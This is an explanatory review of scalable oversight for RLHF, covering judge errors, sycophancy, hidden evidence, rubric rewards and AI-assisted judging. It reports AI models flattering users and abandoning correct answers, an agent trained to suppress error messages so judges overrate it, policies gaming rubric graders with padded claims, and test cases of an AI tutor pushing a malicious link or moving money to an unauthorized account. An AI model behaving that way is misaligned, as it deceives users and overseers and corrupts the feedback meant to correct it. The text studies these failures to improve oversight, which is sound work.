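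These results have some limits. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the judges worked under tight deadlines. The programming experiment also only simulated RLHF with human judges, because its reward didn't come from people. The researchers had noticed that judges wrote roughly two simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward imitated the judges fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the judges' own verdicts.

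More time would probably have reduced the errors but not removed them. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. An error in a summary isn't usually hard to understand once someone points it out, so those judges had enough time and knowledge but didn't notice the errors.

### Agreement, length and tone

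Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with users when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

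To find out whether human judgments were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a statistical model to predict the human pick from those features. The model was right 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Judges rewarded truthfulness. They also rewarded answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive, though not always the top one.

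No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But an answer that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% has a b of about 0.24, and with β at 0.1 the best policy would make it 11 times as likely relative to the other answer.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, and the researchers compared it with truthful answers. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on human judgments, scored the false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human judges also generally picked the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These judges didn't hold the misconceptions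 themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes seem to come more from not knowing the answer than from liking to be agreed with. That liking may be stronger when users rate answers to their own questions.

The evidence that training on these judgments increases sycophancy is more mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some decreased when the researchers instead chose the highest-scoring of several answers. The model was also already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning.

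*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) has since compared 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Abandoning an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version that had been trained further. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The behavior therefore arises after pretraining. But later training includes imitation of example answers as well as human comparisons, so the judges may not be the only cause.

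Length is harder to classify as a bias because a longer answer may be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal annotators picked the higher-quality of two outputs 67% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the lower-quality output in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer, and asked annotators to judge again. They estimated that about 11 of the original 17 percentage points above chance were associated with length. They add that good legal work often needs space to cover exceptions and details. Public voters probably read less carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that some visitors may not read both answers before voting and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

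The best-known example of a model behaving badly because it was trained on approval is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. Its training rewarded responses based on users' clicks. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

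OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. In a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

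Casper and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier. Developers often evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. If people's approval was misleading in training, it is likely to mislead the evaluation in the same way. The GPT-4o episode fits this well, although it isn't a clean experiment, because the click reward was only one of several changes.

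### What the judge can't see

In the reading and programming experiments, judges could find evidence that an output was wrong on the screen or by running a test. Sometimes judges don't have access to that evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from the feedback of judges who watched flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same to the judges as reaching for it.

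Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze such cases mathematically. Let J(π) be the average true value of what a policy π does, and J_obs(π) the average value that the judge believes it has, based on what the judge can see. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects a policy that maximizes J_obs. Suppose this policy, π_obs, isn't one of the truly best policies, and that the truly best policy π* doesn't look best to the judge. Then

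J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*), but J(π_obs) < J(π*)

and so the difference J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs. This difference is the judge's average overestimate minus the judge's average underestimate. It can grow only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less. Lang and colleagues call the first possibility *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, and their main theorem is that at least one of them must occur. "Deceptive" here refers to the judge's false beliefs, and the definition doesn't require the model to have any intention to deceive.

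In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −2 to the user if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, while an untouched system is worth 0. A judge who sees no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install anything. If the judge thinks the two are equally likely, they will value a silent log at −1.5. This is higher than the −2 for a visible error, so training rewards the agent for hiding its errors. The incentive disappears only if the judge believes that at least two thirds of silent logs come from hidden failures.

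A more suspicious judge can also make the result worse for the user. In the overjustification example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the judge suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that prove it did the work. These logs give the judge more information, but the user would prefer not to see them.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated judges, and the trained agents changed their behavior almost exactly where the theory predicted. Giving the learning algorithm the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so comparisons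 can't show how the judge would value the difference, however many are collected.

The reward model can make this worse if it receives the complete record while the judge sees only part, because it can then learn to give high scores to the hidden action itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that in some cases the reward model should train only on what the judge saw.

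The theory shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength in practice, and its judges are simpler than real people. The problem has become more relevant since 2024, as models do more of their work in long series of actions. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute deception by such agents to evaluations based mainly on the final outcome, with no check on the reasoning and tool use that led to it.

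### When judges want different things

Judges can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Casper and colleagues report that in three well-known RLHF projects, judges agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. The usual methods treat the disagreements as noise, although some of them probably reflect real differences in preferences.

Suppose 60% of judges like short answers and 40% like long ones, and the starting model writes both equally often. The Bradley-Terry fit gives short answers about 0.41 more reward. With β at 1, the best policy writes short answers 60% of the time, but with β at 0.1 it writes them 98% of the time, and the minority almost never gets the long answers it prefers. More comparisons would confirm the 60% figure without changing this result. OpenAI's first post about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise acknowledges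 that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

### Which failures belong to the judge

Better judgments can't fix everything that goes wrong in RLHF. Casper and colleagues divide its problems into those of human feedback, of the reward model and of the policy. Wen and colleagues make a related distinction between the reward developers want (such as correctness), the reward human judges give, and the reward the policy trains on. Judgment fails when judges approve of a wrong output, while the reward model fails when it gives a high score to an output that judges would immediately reject.

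By this test, the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment came from a failure of human judgment, while the high-scoring summaries that people disliked in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment came from a failure of the reward model. Even unaided judges could help correct the reward model by making fresh comparisons of the new outputs.

A policy can also fail when all the rewards in training were correct. It may have learned a goal that happened to fit the training examples but is wrong in a new situation. Its outputs may also become less varied, or users may still be able to trick it.

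Help for the judge directly addresses the first group of failures, which includes most of the six causes. One exception is differences between judges, which Casper and colleagues count as a problem of the reward model because a single reward function can't represent people who want different things.

They also separate problems that better RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones that would require a different method. The first group includes carelessness and hidden evidence, and the second includes tasks too difficult for people to evaluate and outputs that mislead them. But they define RLHF more narrowly than a view in which the amount of help the judge gets can vary. If judging with help counts as a different method, a problem can be fundamental in their sense even if such help could solve it.

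Developers could instead try to remove judges' biases from the reward model, but this is difficult because a judge's choice alone doesn't show whether they preferred a longer answer for its content or its length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two ways to make rewards depend less on length. Both reduced that dependence, but they made the reward model worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where judges favored the longer answer.

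## Splitting the judgment into subquestions

When an output is too long or complicated to judge all at once, people can divide the question "Is this output good?" into smaller questions, answer each one, and combine the answers into a verdict. If a smaller question is still too hard, they can divide it again. Models can do some of the dividing, answering and combining.

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from the nonprofit research organization Ought, uses the example of someone choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery. One expert tells her that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another tells her that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. She can't tell which answer is better, so she asks which factors she should consider. She may not be able to judge those answers either, but she can ask which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit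 posts and check the answers against the posts. Once she has a list of factors she trusts, she can ask how glasses and surgery compare on each one, and then go back to the experts' advice.

### Splitting the task or its evaluation

Ought calls the general idea *factored cognition*. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) distinguishes two versions, using the example of finding the nouns in a sentence. In *factored generation*, people divide up the work of finding them and then assemble the list. In *factored evaluation*, people start with two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and divide up the work of deciding which is better. The 2018 shuffling task was factored generation, because the program and the model worked out the answer together.

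Ought started with factored generation and switched to factored evaluation in March 2019. One reason was that experts and trained models can already answer many questions well, so there is little point in rebuilding their answers step by step if people can evaluate them. Another was that evaluations, unlike demonstrations, show a model which mistakes are worse. Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively amplification with reinforcement learning as the distillation step. This makes it the approval version of amplification.

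The third reason was that factored generation needed a huge number of subquestions for any interesting task, but factored evaluation turned out to have the same problem. In the 2019 experiments, judges who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly. Ought reports an extreme case in which 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

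### Combining the answers

People make mistakes on the smaller questions too, and the rule for combining their answers affects how much harm those mistakes do. The strictest rule passes an output only if every part passes. Suppose an output has four parts, and people judge each part correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A good output then passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and an output with one bad part passes 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). With 20 parts, a good output passes only 12% of the time, so dividing more finely requires more reliable answers or several people on each part. Averaging the parts reduces the effect of any single mistake, but an output with one fatal flaw among 20 parts would score 95% even if people judged every part correctly.

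Ought (2020) tested the strict rule on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and the subclaims with quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine them. Each participant saw one step of the argument, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely that subclaim or claim was to be true.

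Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Ought chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Participants also disagreed widely about individual steps.

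Ought then examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting. In eight of them, participants hadn't noticed that evidence for part of the claim was missing. One of the claims was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because no quotation from the review stated what the reviewer had left out.

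### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI tried splitting a much larger task in a fixed way. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The data would have been more than 50 times as expensive if people had read a whole book for each summary they wrote or judged.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarized every passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. People wrote example summaries at each level and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers then trained a reward model and the policy in the usual way. The judges checked each summary only against the text it summarized. Above the lowest level, that text was a series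 of summaries, usually written by a model, so a judge could compare two summaries of a novel without reading the novel.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, and human summaries sometimes got these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. But at the largest model size, training on comparisons clearly beat imitation alone, even though the judges making them hadn't read the books.

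The summaries often read like lists of events and lacked the coherence of summaries written by people. They also scored much lower than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from one level to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote about a marriage proposal. A judge at the next level would have considered a summary accurate if it repeated the proposal.

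The researchers would have preferred to let judges consult the original text when a summary seemed confusing. They chose the simpler arrangement without this option partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so much of the reason for splitting books into such small pieces is gone. Training on all levels of the books worked no better than training on the first section of each book, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

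### Rubrics

Developers now often split judgments with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The project involved 262 physicians across 60 countries. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they still didn't reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

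Rubrics can also provide the reward in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes their use on open-ended questions that no program can check, and in mathematics, where they can penalize bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

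where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common error counted for 0.9. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An answer that misses only the essential one still scores 0.66, even if the essential criterion was the correct diagnosis. If a rubric has a single criterion, a correct final answer, the formula reduces to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

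Models did most of the work in this system. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded the outputs. Human expertise entered mainly through the reference answers. One experiment compared several rewards by training models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing them on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
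| An overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric raises the HealthBench score by about 8 points over the simple rating, and using both raises it by 12. This comparison somewhat favors rubrics, because HealthBench also grades with them. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics also improved scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% compared with the simple rating.

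Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall when the grading model read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating. This worked better than combining the criteria with a formula. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, did worse because it left out the specific requirements of each prompt.

### What the rubric leaves out

The parts of a split judgment have to cover everything that matters, just as the assistants' jobs do in recursive reward modeling. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Answer A meets eight of them and answer B meets seven, so their rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. But A also recommends a dangerous dose, which no criterion covers. By the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 150 when β is 0.02. If dangerous doses were equally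 common among high-scoring and low-scoring answers, training would not change their frequency. They become more common if they tend to accompany something the rubric rewards, such as more detail.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect separately from mistakes in applying the criteria. They trained models on medical and science rubrics and checked the grading model's decisions against three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the grader accepted an answer that had only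 some of them, so these criteria probably needed further splitting.

Better grading didn't solve the coverage problem. Strong models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to the rubrics' content as an explanation, because 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. A policy can meet more of these criteria by making more claims, whether or not the claims are true, and can meet a criterion about seeing a doctor by adding a standard disclaimer. No people took part in these comparisons, so human readers might have preferred the longer answers.

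One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. It can't supply a criterion that was missing from the start. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the criteria and repairs them before training. Either method could add the missing criterion about doses, but only if something in the process recognizes that the dose is wrong.

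### Dividing questions between people and a model

Rubric training mostly uses models as graders. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether splitting a judgment into subquestions helps people. The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, facts to look up, long texts, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered them, and so did more than 420 people without specialist training, who could search the web.

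The researchers left out one source of questions because the model already got 98.3% of them right. On the 952 remaining test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the human and model answers according to their confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to show that this gain was real. The people were right and the model wrong on 85 questions, but the best-performing method chose the human answer on only 9 of these, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, the model's confidence barely predicted whether it was right.

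Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on questions where the model had low confidence. In one condition, participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, called *subtask delegation*, the model divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It asked for human input on those where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and then combined everything into a final answer. The test set for this comparison had 122 questions. The table shows how many the majority answer got right:

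| Source | Questions | People alone | With two model answers | With subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
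| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Showing people the two answers raised the accuracy of individual participants from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it answered incorrectly. When the model was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. So most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers. The accuracy of majority answers rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, perhaps because voting had already removed some individual mistakes.

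With subtasks, individual accuracy fell slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3%, but the effect varied greatly between sources. Majority accuracy rose by 10 points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on HLE (two questions).

The most convincing success is FACTS Search, whose questions often require several separate facts, such as which politician joined a BBC council in the year of two other events. People handled almost half of the subtasks and could look up each fact separately, and the combined answers beat both people alone and the model alone. On QuALITY, people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the final score was exactly the same as the model's score alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that dividing the question helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the model answered nearly everything itself and performed as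 usual.

Delegation lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 41.7 points, from six correct answers to one. Many of these questions require an expert to consider several constraints at once, for example when working out a molecule's structure. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked people for no help, and still reached the wrong answer. The drop may be overstated because the correct option always came first on this test, and people chose the first option unusually often.

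The deception results were worst. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of delegation as "+0pp" in their introduction, but their detailed results show that accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. The model had split up the topic of each conversation instead of the question about it. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced 10 subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

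Participants only had to say whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious. About two thirds of the conversations in the full datasets were deceptive, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have done fairly well. A score of zero suggests that many of the combined answers didn't address the question. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behavior fits its stated goal, but they haven't tested this.

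The paper also contradicts itself about what participants saw. It describes an interface that displayed the model's answers to the subtasks, but elsewhere says that participants worked without seeing them. This affects one of its conclusions, that delegation carries less risk of people copying the model's mistakes because they don't see the model's answers.

### Flaws that lie between the parts

Splitting a judgment into subquestions helps most when the material is long or the judge is likely to overlook something. It let Wu and colleagues' judges give useful feedback on summaries of books they hadn't read. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made grading models better at picking the answer medical practitioners had approved over a deliberately altered version. The smallest models improved the most, which fits the idea that a list of things to look for helps a grader that would otherwise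 miss them.

But some flaws aren't in any one part. If two claims in the forty-claim report contradict each other, each may look plausible when a judge checks it alone. Checking every pair for contradictions would take 780 comparisons, and checking every group of three would take 9,880. Having someone read the whole report would be quicker, but then its length becomes a problem again.

Questions about a text's overall effect can be just as hard to divide. Ought gives the example of a paragraph from a film review that sympathetically describes a woman's series of bad days. The whole paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes the film, though no single sentence does. Ought expects that larger trees of claims would capture such nuances. Wu and colleagues are less sure that more division would help with novels, where love or resentment may build up through details too small for any chapter summary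 to mention.

Splitting a question also can't supply knowledge that nobody involved has. It helps when the question depends on a chain of facts that people can look up one by one, but a hard chemistry question may split into chemistry questions that are still too hard for the judge.

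## Giving the judge a model's answers and evidence

A judge who can't answer a chemistry question, or the smaller questions it splits into, can ask a model that knows more chemistry. The judge then has to decide how far to believe the model, and the difficulty of deciding depends on what the model provides.

| Help | What the judge sees | What the judge must still do | What it makes up for |
|---|---|---|---|
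| Chat | Replies to any question the judge asks | Choose the questions and notice wrong replies | Missing knowledge, and time to read a long text |
| Verdict | The model's rating of the output | Decide whether to accept it | Missing knowledge and time |
| Explanation | The model's reasons for its verdict | Check the facts and the reasoning | Missing knowledge |
| Confidence score | How sure the model is, usually as a percentage | Decide how much weight to give the verdict | Time, by showing which verdicts need a closer look |
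| Search results and quotes | Passages from web pages or documents | Work out whether they support the output | Missing knowledge, and time to search |

Showing the judge the model's verdict leaves the judge the least to do. But a judge who always accepts that verdict adds nothing, because the developers could have trained on the model's verdicts directly.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people question a model freely before answering test questions. This was the first test of a design called *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check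 the result. In Bowman and colleagues' simplified version, participants could only chat with the model, not train it, and the answer keys of two existing tests replaced the experts.

MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level, tested whether the model could make up for participants' lack of knowledge. On QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so it tested whether the model could make up for a lack of time. The model had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. Five people took each test, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

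| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

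People using the model beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tests. These figures come from only eight people, because the researchers excluded the top performer in each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a judge of real outputs wouldn't. This probably didn't matter much, because they hardly improved between the first and second half of their work with the model.

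The MMLU result may not require any skill at questioning the model. On questions with four choices, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as these people did alone. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score about 76%. People with the model scored almost exactly that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect from the chat transcripts that this strategy explains part of the gain.

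It can't explain the QuALITY result, because nobody knew the stories in advance. Participants there used the model largely to find the relevant part of the story. They asked it for a quote that contained the answer, or searched for an unusual word it had mentioned, and then read that part themselves. On MMLU they had less to check the model against, and they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

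### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues studied a task closer to real RLHF, in which judges decided whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct. The judges had no such training but could search the web.

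The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what the quotes showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. They sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining attempts with that verdict as the model's confidence, which therefore ranged from 50% to 100%.

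The model was right 87.7% of the time, individual judges 75.1% and majority votes of judges 80.6%. Combining the two did better than either. The researchers kept the model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the judges' majority vote on the other 280 sentences. This is *routing*, which Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization, and it raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain follows from a short formula:

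routed accuracy = model's accuracy + s × (h − m)

where s is the share of cases sent to people, and h and m are the accuracy of people and of the model on those cases. Here s was 14.6%, h was 71.3% and m was 60.5%, so routing added 1.6 points.

Routing therefore helps only if people do better than the model on the cases they receive. For that to happen, the model must be less confident where it makes mistakes, and people must not find the same cases equally hard. Both conditions held in this experiment. The model's accuracy was 27 points lower on the low-confidence sentences than overall, while the judges' accuracy was only 9 points lower.

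The measured gain is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, although a range of other thresholds also helped. A more serious limit is that people never see the model's confident mistakes. The model was wrong on about 236 sentences, and more than half of these errors went unreviewed, since only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people.

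A model's confidence can also be accurate on average and still be useless for routing. If a model reports 65% confidence in every answer and is right 65% of the time, it is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to send to a person. For routing to work, the model must be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

That condition often fails, as it did for Xu and colleagues. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested a wider range of routing methods on 3,957 questions about topics such as unsafe actions by AI agents, deception and bias. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of them. On another 12.7%, it was wrong but most unaided people were right, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0% accuracy.

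The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human judgment. Even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal was too weak to find most of the cases where people could have corrected the model.

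### Quotes or a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checking model could also help people judge the 280 doubtful sentences. Unaided judges were right more often than the model on these sentences, so it wasn't obvious that the model would help. Nine groups of judges each saw a different part of the model's output and were warned that the model could be wrong. A tenth group worked without the model. The table gives the average accuracy of individual judges.

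| What the judges saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone, or quotes and reasoning without a verdict (three groups) | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | About 53% |
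| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | About 46% |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The approximate figures follow from the study's averages and regression coefficients. Reasoning with a verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and, through over-reliance, lowered it by about 16 points when the model was wrong. Since the model was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, the two effects mostly cancelled out. Quotes alone helped less when the model was right but did no harm when it was wrong.

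Judges still followed the model's verdict too often when they could see its confidence score. The score was never above about 62% on these sentences, which was a clear sign that the verdict was doubtful.

This kind of error is especially bad for RLHF. On the sentences the model got wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict raised the judges' error rate from 38.5% to about 55%. That is above one half, so collecting more ratings would no longer help.

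Accuracy on ordinary sentences could hide the problem. If each kind of help had the same effects on a set where the model was right 87.7% of the time, reasoning with a verdict would raise the judges' accuracy by about 11 points, and quotes would raise it by only about 7. Reasoning with a verdict misled people most, but it would look better because the model would seldom be wrong. Routing sends people the cases where the model is often wrong, so an assistant should be judged by how accurate people are with its help on those cases.

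Quotes might work better than a verdict, most likely because they leave the inference to the judge. Jain and colleagues illustrate the model's output with the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One quote gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg, and another gives the content of 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 mg. A judge can compare these numbers without knowing anything about nutrition. If the model had misread them and called the claim false, the quotes would still have been correct, and a judge who saw only the quotes would have had no wrong verdict to copy.

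The model still affects the judgment by choosing the quotes. The benefit seems to have come from that choice, because unselected search results made almost no difference. The choice can also mislead a judge, since a set of accurate quotes can leave out the one that matters.

The evidence that a verdict with reasoning misleads people is stronger than the evidence that quotes help them. The p-values for over-reliance on a verdict with reasoning were below 0.001. The improvement from quotes had a p-value of 0.023, which is not very convincing when nine kinds of help are compared with the same baseline, and quotes weren't significantly better overall than most of the other kinds.

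Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found similar results in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, where 80 people checked claims using a model's explanations, search results, or both. People with explanations were faster than people with search results and about as accurate on average, but they trusted wrong explanations too much. Showing both was no better than showing search results alone, so adding evidence may not undo the harm of a wrong explanation.

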